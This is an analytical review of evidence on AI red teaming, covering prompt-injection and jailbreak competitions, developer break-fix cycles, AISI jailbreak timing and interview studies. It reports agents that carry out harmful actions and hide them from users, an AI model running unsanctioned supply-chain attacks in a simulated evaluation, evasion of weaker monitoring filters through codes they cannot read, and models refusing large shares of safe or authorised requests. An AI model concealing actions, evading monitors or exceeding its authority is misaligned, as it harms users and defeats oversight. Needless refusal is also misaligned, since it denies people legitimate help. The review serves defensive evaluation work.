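Both early exercises targeted chatbots. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan held a month-long competition to attack AI agents, with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant had to obtain another person's records. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

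More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Entrants broke every model repeatedly, and on every kind of behaviour they were asked to elicit. Hidden prompt injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because the two kinds of attack were not always tried in the same scenarios. Even so, a bank whose chatbot reads uploaded documents would have good reason to spend more of its testing time on the documents than on the chat box.

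The paper's overall average success rate of 12.7% is a share of user sessions, which can contain several attempts. The rate per attempt is about 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. Zou and colleagues also warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may have been inflated because the model joined late, after entrants had practiced on other models for weeks.

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Most agents broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. A typical entrant would have needed more tries, because these attacks had already worked at least once. The result still shows that an attack developed for one product can work against another.

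### The competition on hidden instructions

Later in 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week competition on hidden prompt injections, with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The team includes staff of CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

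The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business and household tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each, the user had given the agent a harmless task and the attacker controlled one piece of the material the agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the concealment. Concealment matters because most people read an agent's summary of its work and not the full log.

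Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, entrants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A buyer who saw only the 0.5% figure could easily miss that the most resistant model had failed in about a third of the scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this kind of attack. Rates are likely to be lower in practice, because entrants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally surround some of the models.

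But these rates are not an upper bound, because a better attacker could exceed them under the same conditions, as GPT-Red did when OpenAI ran it on the scenarios from a 2025 competition. The rates were also lower because an attack counted only if the agent concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of these counted as successes. An action such as sending a bank customer's money to a thief does most of its harm even if the agent reports it afterwards.

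Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and an Anthropic model did best. Anonymous model names gave some protection against bias among the entrants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. Neither rules out bias in the scenarios, which developers with models in the competition helped design.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken a robust model (one that entrants seldom broke) often worked on less robust models, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

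They suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. The pattern could also arise simply because an attack that beats the hardest target is likely to work well in general. Entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may have exaggerated the effect. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. However, Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in the earlier competition, along with a tendency for models from the same developer to share weaknesses.

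A company that uses a less robust model should test it when it learns of a successful attack on a leading model. If a vendor reports that its product withstood a large collection of known attacks, the company should also ask which models those attacks had originally beaten, because a good score mostly shows resistance to attacks that beat easier targets. In the collection of 2,679 attacks, for example, 344 had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, since more attacks had succeeded against the weaker model.

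### Capability and robustness

Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions, a measure of its capability. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

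With only 13 models, this is weak evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong protective effect or with none. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from the most capable model to the least. But Zou and colleagues saw no proportional gain in robustness between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much larger GPT-4.5.

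Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. That fits the results, although the competition did not test it by training the same model in different ways. Either way, a security leader should not assume that a product is secure because its model does well on general benchmarks.

### Manual and automated attempts on Crucible

Users of Crucible, the practice site whose records Dreadnode analysed, also chose what to attack and how. Mulla and colleagues found a higher solve rate for automation, at 69.5% of cases. This is consistent with their separate results for 160 fully automated and 187 mixed cases.

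Two other figures in the paper need correcting. The abstract gives 5.2% as the share of users who used automation, but it is the share of cases (347 of roughly 6,600). The paper also lists successful manual work as 5.2 times faster than automated work, but its median times differ by a factor of nearly eight.

Because users chose their own method, the manual group also contains most of the casual visitors. Someone who left after a few messages counts as a manual failure, so the manual solve rate would probably have been lower even if automation had not helped.

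Automation still had the higher success rate on most challenges when the two groups were compared on the same challenge, which removes differences in difficulty. But these comparisons rest on very small numbers. On the hardest challenge, 6% of automated cases succeeded, compared with 4% of manual ones, and the 6% probably represents one person.

The Crucible data are more useful for studying persistence. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but 48.79% of cases ended in a solution. Still, 41.1% of users never solved anything.

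*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a later competition, for which entrants submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending programs in March and April 2026. The programs then competed against each other.

### Existence and frequency

One confirmed success in a competition is strong evidence that a fault exists, but a lack of successes is less reliable evidence that there is none. Participants found no successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. However, successes against every model were still accumulating at a roughly steady rate when the competition closed, so more time would probably have produced more.

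The success rates from these exercises don't show how often a fault would occur in use, which is much harder to determine. The rates also measure different things from one another.

| Exercise | People | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | The attacker's own rating | About 35% of attacks |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | Acceptance by the judges | 42% of submissions, or 15% of conversations |
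| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | The agent broke its rules | 12.7% of sessions, or about 3.4% of attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | Usually a harmful action that the user would not notice | 12.8% of submissions, or 3.2% of attempts |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | Solving the challenge | 48.79% of cases, or 1.97% of attempts |

Even with a common definition, the rates would depend on who took part and how hard they tried. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's study, and the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the competition on hidden instructions. One Crucible user sent 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the site's total. About a quarter of the total went to the hardest challenge, where almost none succeeded. Leaving out that challenge would raise the overall success rate from 1.97% to about 2.6%, even though no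 system would be less secure.

Many successful attacks can also come from very few ideas. In the competition on hidden instructions, one entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. As with the automated tools that Zorz described, the number of successful attacks does not measure the number of faults.

Prizes also influence which attacks entrants pursue. The 2025 agent competition paid out $171,800, with rewards for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a target, so an entrant who had found one reliable attack had a reason to reuse it widely. The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, although a criminal would care much more about going unnoticed than about brevity.

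The wording of the instructions may matter too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's study and the 2025 agent competition, and gave them to an otherwise unchanged automated attacker. Across 22,500 attacks, instructions that included examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that explicitly defined the harm with lower ones. Organisers therefore face a trade-off, because a clear definition helps the judges but may reduce what the attackers find. The attackers in this experiment were language models, and people might respond differently.

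Comparisons over time are also difficult. Gray Swan now repeats its competition on hidden instructions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. A larger one followed in October, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that at the time of the first Arena contest in September 2024, skilled entrants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. He said models have since become substantially more robust, but attacking agents takes more technical knowledge, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

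A falling success rate could therefore mean better models, fewer capable attackers or both. Organisers could help separate the two by keeping one older model in every round. If entrants broke it as often as before, a lower rate on the new models would be much stronger evidence that models had improved.

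## What companies report from testing and repairing their own systems

Entrants in a public competition can only attack a product, but its developer can also repair the flaws testers find and have them attack again. Company records are therefore the main public evidence on whether this cycle of testing and repair makes systems safer. The companies have a stake in the answer, and their records seldom separate the effect of red teaming from the effects of their other changes.

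### Microsoft's record to October 2024

Microsoft's AI red team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the products into models, which customers typically reach through a cloud service, and complete systems, such as assistants and plug-ins. In one operation against a complete system, testers combined several techniques, including hand-written prompt injections, to extract private user data. The attack depended on what the surrounding software let the model do, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

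In 2021 Microsoft's red team worked mainly on the security of applications. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Microsoft began adding language models to its products, more of the team's operations looked for harmful content. The team still tests for data theft, leaked passwords and ways for an attacker to run code on Microsoft's machines. The shift probably reflects what Microsoft was releasing and what its customers might complain about, and it is not evidence that security faults became rarer.

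The paper gives the number of operations and products, but not how many faults the team found or what share of them product teams repaired. A security leader therefore can't use it to estimate how often such an operation finds something serious. The team also chose which cases to publish. Those cases show that red teaming can find certain kinds of fault, and they are enough to test the claim that a benchmark of the model would miss those faults.

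### Two cases that a model benchmark would miss

The first case is the video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, an open-source video program. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to internal addresses that the outsider cannot reach directly. A benchmark that sends prompts to the model and scores its replies would not have tested FFmpeg. The application would have been just as exposed even if the model had refused every harmful request.

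But an ordinary scanner that lists out-of-date components might have found the same flaw at much lower cost. The case therefore supports testing the whole system more strongly than it supports using a red team to do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a similar example from outside researchers, who showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from the lengths of the pieces they arrived in. The weakness was in how the data was transmitted, not in the model, so only a safer way of transmitting it could stop the attack.

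In the second case, testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. One user had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice and a third spoke of self-harm. A benchmark with one prompt and one reply would not catch a chatbot that answers the first message well but, 15 messages later, agrees with the user that nobody would miss them. Even a transcript of the whole conversation can be hard to score, because a reply that comforts one person may upset another.

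Microsoft's red team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and list the possible harms by severity. The case shows a gap in benchmarks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how the chatbots performed.

Developers have since automated part of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes tests in which a program plays the user in a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The conversation changes with the model's replies, and OpenAI scores every reply. Tests like these would catch some of the problems Microsoft's testers looked for by hand. People still had to decide which users to simulate and what counts as a bad reply.

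### The division between PyRIT and people

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT because it had too many products to test by hand. The tool can generate attacks, rewrite prompts in other forms, use a language model to conduct whole attacking conversations, and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it moved the team from fully manual work to manual work with automated support. They leave it to people to decide which risks to put first, how to attack a complete system, and how to define a harm that nobody has defined before.

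They also want people to judge results that depend on expertise, culture or emotion. When the team tested a multilingual model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, fluent speakers wrote and assessed the attacks. Microsoft has since looked outside the company for more of this knowledge. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

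This arrangement is hard on the testers, who read a great deal of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that teams let testers stop when they need to and provide mental health support. A security leader who plans to keep people in the process should budget for both.

Some of the division reflects the tools of 2024, before programs such as GPT-Red outdid human competitors at writing attacks.

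### The break-fix cycle for Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) is Microsoft's most detailed account of repeated repair. It describes a five-stage cycle for Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft released in April 2024. The smallest could run on a smartphone.

1. Data: staff adapted public collections of safety examples, in some cases by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers. They also made new collections aimed at particular risks that the red team had reported.
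2. Training: they mixed the safety examples with ordinary ones and trained the model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers.
3. Benchmarks: they scored candidate versions for safety and for general quality. They moved back and forth between training and benchmarks, trying different mixtures of data, before choosing a candidate for the red team.
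4. Red teaming: Microsoft's AI red team, which worked independently of the training staff, attacked the candidates.
5. Diagnosis: staff used the benchmark scores and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, and these guided the data for the next round.

The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. The "low-skilled" one was a typical user who asked directly for harmful content, and the "intermediate" one used well-known jailbreaks and simple encodings. Each tried single messages and longer conversations. PyRIT ran many of the attacks, and the testers checked and corrected its scores by hand. The testers themselves carried out the subtler conversations, which start innocently and escalate. They did not imitate an expert with weeks to spend, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would withstand one.

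After several rounds, Microsoft ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models with and without the safety training. The trained models produced 75% less harmful content on average across the categories of harm. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the cycle works, and write that it dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can.

### What the 75% fall can show

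The comparison does not separate the effect of red teaming from that of added training. The "before" models had no safety training. The "after" models had been through several rounds that included public safety data, Microsoft's own data and selection by benchmark, as well as the red team's findings. Ordinary safety training on the public data might have produced most of the fall. Haider and colleagues also do not report results for a model that had only one round, which they would need to support their claim about repetition.

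A fairer test would give two copies of the same model the same number of training rounds and the same amount of safety data. Staff would use the red team's findings to choose the data for only one of the copies. A second red team that had seen neither copy would then attack both. Models as small as Phi-3 would suit this experiment because they cost far less to train than leading models.

Another problem is that the test prompts came from the same red team whose reports had guided the training. The paper doesn't say whether any of the prompts, or close variants, were in the training data. If they were, part of the fall would show only that the models had learned those examples. However, the red team chose its categories of harm separately from the training staff, which makes it less likely that the training was simply tailored to the test.

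Microsoft's other measurements suggest a more modest achievement than the 75% improvement does. In its automated jailbreak benchmark, the three finished Phi-3 models gave a harmful reply in 10.7% to 12.3% of cases, compared with 11.4% for Gemma, 13.0% for Llama 3 and 15.6% for Mistral, which are similar models from other developers. Those developers had used their own methods, so this comparison doesn't test the cycle either. But it indicates that after the cycle, Phi-3 was about as resistant to jailbreaks as the better of its competitors.

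A relative figure also omits the starting rate. A fall in harmful replies from 80% to 20% is a 75% reduction, and so is a fall from 4% to 1%. Haider and colleagues warn that their rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke failures.

### From findings to automated tests

A red team's finding is more useful if developers can check for it again after every change. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how the company turns red teaming findings into repeatable tests. Specialists first write a clear description of the threat and probe the model informally. As they learn what works, they standardise their methods. A language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations on their inputs, and the company runs these as an automated evaluation. Anthropic had used this process for national security risks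 and for election integrity.

Suppose a tester poses as a relative and gets the bank's chatbot to discuss another customer's account. The bank could replay that conversation as a regression test, and could also generate 1,000 versions with different relatives, reasons and tones to check whether the repair covers similar requests. Once someone has written the rule for judging whether an attempt succeeded, the larger test takes little more effort to run.

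The Waterloo experiment with two automated tools showed that such variations can be more alike than they look. The main benefit of automating tests for old findings is that it frees skilled testers to look for new ones.

Anthropic also described a training loop in which one model generates attacks, developers train another to resist them, and the process repeats. In its 2024 description, the company said it hoped to understand how effective the loop was, and gave no results. OpenAI later used the same idea on a much larger scale when it trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red.

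OpenAI runs regression tests before major releases. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it says it checked that jailbreaks from all its previous testing periods were still covered, and was also running new attacks with its latest automated red teamers.

### OpenAI's successive models

The 2026 system cards provide a longer record than the Phi-3 paper because they compare each release with the one before. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

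Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks that programs had written to defeat its earlier models, and the company says it expects those models to score lower. Suppose two models each resist 90% of all attacks but fail on different ones. If testers build a set entirely from attacks that beat the older model, the older model will score 0% and the newer one 100%, although neither is more robust.

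As a partial precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacking program that had played no part in producing the training data. A high score on that half shows that Astra learned more than the particular attacks it trained on. The precaution does not remove the bias against the older models, because this program's attacks were also aimed at those models.

A second test is more convincing because its automated attackers converse with each model and adapt to its replies, so the result does not depend on a list of attacks that had already worked on the older model. These attackers were also absent from training and, according to OpenAI, quite different from the ones it had used. A model succeeds only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models on this test too.

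OpenAI and an outside tester, Gray Swan, both measured resistance to prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions in OpenAI's own automated attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, lower by a factor of about three.

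The two measures differ, so the factors are not directly comparable. Still, a larger gain against OpenAI's own attacks is to be expected, because the company trains its models against an automated attacker of the same kind. A buyer should give more weight to the outside figure. For an agent that can move money, an 8.5% chance that an attacker succeeds after 15 tries is high enough to matter.

These results don't isolate the effect of red teaming any better than the Phi-3 paper did. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its original training data, its general abilities and several kinds of safety training. OpenAI believes that robustness training explains the high refusal rates, which is plausible, but it publishes no version of Astra without that training. OpenAI also warns that its models may recognise some alignment tests as tests, which limits what good behaviour in those tests can show.

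### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by timing how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works across a range of harmful requests. This is far more useful to a criminal than a single harmful reply. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests related to biological weapons, the first took 10 minutes to defeat and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

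The experts also had to invent an attack to beat the second system, whereas an attack that was already public had worked on the first. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than the experts did. AISI's findings are better evidence of improvement than a developer's own score, because the institute neither built nor sells the systems.

The comparison still covers only two systems, with one time for each, so luck may have affected the result. AISI does not name the systems or say whether one company made both. The experts also had more experience by the second test. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the team, calls time a rough metric and says that attackers have found more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. If the experts had improved in those six months, the true gain in security would be larger than the times suggest.

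The improvement was also narrow. According to Davies, defeating one model's defences took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A bank should therefore not assume that a vendor's well-publicised work on preventing biological misuse has made its chatbot better at protecting account details.

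Red teaming probably contributed to these gains, since companies worked with AISI to find and block attacks. But AISI lists other causes, including new training techniques and filters that monitor conversations as they happen. It isn't possible to tell from AISI's times how much each contributed.

In 2026 AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had needed about six hours to break the cyber safeguards of the newest ChatGPT model. The earlier biological test took seven hours, but because the two tests covered different subjects, the similar times don't show that progress has stalled.

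Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, computing costs and the number of queries matter more than the hours a person spends.

### New faults

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, which is one reason they favour continuous attack and defence over a single round. They give no example, but AISI describes how adding a filter can do so. If the filter is a weaker model than the one it protects, an attacker may be able to communicate with the main model in a language or code that the filter cannot interpret. The filter then provides less protection as the main model becomes more capable.

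A safeguard can also fail by stopping legitimate work. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that watches for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions and can pause or end the task. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes interrupt harmless activity, including long tasks with no obvious link to security. A company that relies on the agent overnight would experience this side effect of the repair as a fault.

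A system can also improve on the faults its developer tests for while getting worse in other ways. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. At the end of September, AISI published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated, and there is no evidence that any repair caused them. The result is still a reason to have someone other than the developer test a system after each round of repairs.

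### Needless refusals

The easiest way to reduce harmful replies is to refuse more requests. Haider and colleagues measured refusals with XSTest, a public benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
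| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off between refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, and the table partly supports this. The exception is Llama 3, which refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many safe ones. This suggests that much of the needless refusal was avoidable. Haider and colleagues say Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, their own model, which understates the difference.

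OpenAI's figures on biology requests show how the balance can move from one release to the next.

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply to a severe request | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe reply to a request with both harmless and harmful uses | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| No needless refusal of a harmless request | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals fell sharply while unsafe replies rose a little. Astra then cut unsafe replies to severe requests from 5.7% to 0.2%, but needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Most people would accept that trade-off for requests about biological weapons. It might be a poor one for a bank's chatbot if the refused requests came from customers reporting fraud. Astra still did better than GPT-5.5 in all three rows, so a developer can reduce both unsafe replies and needless refusals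 over several releases, even if one of them rises in a single release.

The problem is worst in computer security, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. OpenAI says it expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. In its tests of authorised defensive work, the ordinary version completed 7.4% of cyber red-teaming tasks, compared with 76.9% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected organisations wider access. A company's own red team could therefore find the ordinary product almost useless. Giving vetted users different limits is one way to avoid setting the same level of caution for everyone.

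### Scoring the request and the response separately

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, propose a way to measure both kinds of failure. They work for Scale, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Graders score the user's request before they see the reply, because a harmless reply can make a suspicious request look innocent, and a dangerous reply can do the opposite. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

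The two scores together determine the severity. If the model produces a working vulnerability scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user had named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. To find such refusals, testers write prompts on the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises.

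This scoring method improves on a single attack success rate, which counts every success equally and doesn't measure how well the model helps honest users. But it depends heavily on the graders. An attacker can claim to be checking their own code, so Scale scores what the person actually asks for and judges the conversation as a whole. That should expose many cover stories, but some attackers and defenders will make identical requests.

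In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse on six models and used a language model to judge the replies. The worst performer, which anyone can download and run, gave a harmful and usable reply to 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Oathout and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one model can switch to a more permissive one, so refusing an honest developer's basic question doesn't protect anyone.

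The ranking is based on single-message tests, although Scale recommends testing models as agents that write and run code. A model that refused everything would have scored 0%, so rates below 1% are impressive only if those models still help defenders. Testers can check this with requests from real defenders. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, used 2,390 interactions from a US college cyber defence competition to study how often models refuse authorised work.

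### Repairs that fit only known attacks

After repeated rounds of testing and repair, a model can resist the methods its testers favour but remain vulnerable to others. Microsoft's red team saw this with Phi-3.5, which followed Phi-3 in August 2024. The version it tested usually refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks in all four languages tested. But testers who engaged it in role-play over several messages got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four, including English.

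The resistance to common jailbreaks is a real gain because many attackers copy what they find online. But a benchmark built from those jailbreaks would have given Phi-3.5 a good score and missed the role-play.

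## Interviews, field studies and the charge of security theatre

Developers seldom publish what happens between a red team's report and a repair, such as an argument over whether a fault is serious enough to delay a launch. Researchers have studied this by interviewing testers and watching them work. The two most detailed studies suggest that organisations often restrict what a red team may challenge, or leave it unclear whether anyone acted on its findings.

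### The two field studies

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved testing generative AI for harm to users. They found the first participants on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord and asked them to suggest others. Five were university researchers, and most of the rest worked for technology companies or outsourcing firms. More than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience, and only two were women. The main interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. Two coders labelled passages in the transcripts, and the team sorted the 266 labels into 31 categories to look for common themes.

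*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews, most of them conducted in the second half of 2023. The interviewees were company staff, outside specialists whom companies had hired, and people who had organised or taken part in public events. The researchers also observed three such events: the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, the AI Democracy Projects, and Hack the Future in the Greenwood district of Tulsa. The study was a joint project of Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a non-profit that had helped host the DEF CON event.

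Neither sample is representative. People who recommend one another for interviews may share the same complaints, and some of what the Chinese testers described reflects China's rules on online content. The 2023 interviews also predate the automated attackers that have since outperformed people.

### Why organisations act on findings or ignore them

Eleven of the participants in China said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. Fixing problems that late can require expensive rework. One tester at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win, because this would avoid trouble later.

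Another tester described a project on AI weather-prediction software. His team got into the back end, paused the sensors that supplied the system, and produced fake reports of weather disasters. The managers at first thought they could use the reports to promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw. This is only one side of the story, but it suggests that serious findings can meet more resistance, since fixing them may require a new design.

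Some practitioners defended late testing. One told Singh and colleagues that red teaming ideally comes late because the product's use and setting are clear by then. Another, who trained models, said her team red-teamed only major releases, since a full exercise for every new setting would cost too much and slow down experiments. These are good reasons to test a finished product, but they don't justify waiting until then to raise objections to its design. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper. Neither study measured whether earlier testing leads to more repairs.

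The people who know how to repair a fault may also lack the authority to do it. The model trainer said she could change a model's data and training objective but had no control over how customers used it. In her view, the people with the power to reduce harm work much closer to the customer than the people who know how to reduce it.

Testers may also need more than a striking example. One practitioner said that colleagues push back when a proposed policy rests on a single harmful output, so testers look for similar cases and then try to measure the problem. Time spent measuring one problem delays work on others. A bank may need to collect this evidence if its chatbot sometimes gives insensitive advice, but not if the chatbot leaks a customer's statement.

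Regulation can narrow the work too. An outside expert on a Chinese government project received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would then probably not single it out. A company with that aim has little reason to look for harms that the regulator hasn't listed.

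In one of the better examples, a team testing a psychological therapy system arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. The team considered this a duty because the users were helping it test the product.

Interviews are good evidence of why a finding met resistance, because the people involved can describe the dispute. They can't show how many faults remain in a product, and samples like these can't show how often companies ignore their testers. Testers may not even know what happened to their findings, since Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told outside testers what they had done about the problems reported.

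### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors asked whether the term describes AI red teaming. They examined six published exercises, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers.

All six exercises found risky or harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. Only three produced public examples of the findings, and none came with a full account of its cost. Developers often gave too little detail about their fixes for outsiders to judge whether the fixes had addressed the risks.

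Feffer and Sinha make a narrower charge than the phrase "security theatre" suggests. They write that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on security theatre, but they accept that companies may use it effectively in private. They also report that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is the best argument against calling the whole practice theatre.

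The absence of cancelled releases is weak evidence, because the team found its cases through public reports and news stories. A company that abandoned a model after testing would have had less reason to publicise the exercise.

The evidence on how developers respond to outside research is more troubling. Feffer and Sinha found that most of the published weaknesses had persisted, even where researchers had told the developers about them. In one exception, researchers had got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. They published their findings 90 days after notifying OpenAI, which then made changes. Publication may have prompted the changes, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

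OpenAI's 2026 safety documents partly address the complaint about missing follow-up. They compare failure rates between releases, so outside readers can see that some results changed, but usually not which finding led to which repair.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that neither safety training nor red teaming can guarantee a safe model, even after several rounds of both. They say companies compensate with visible routines that make their safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators.

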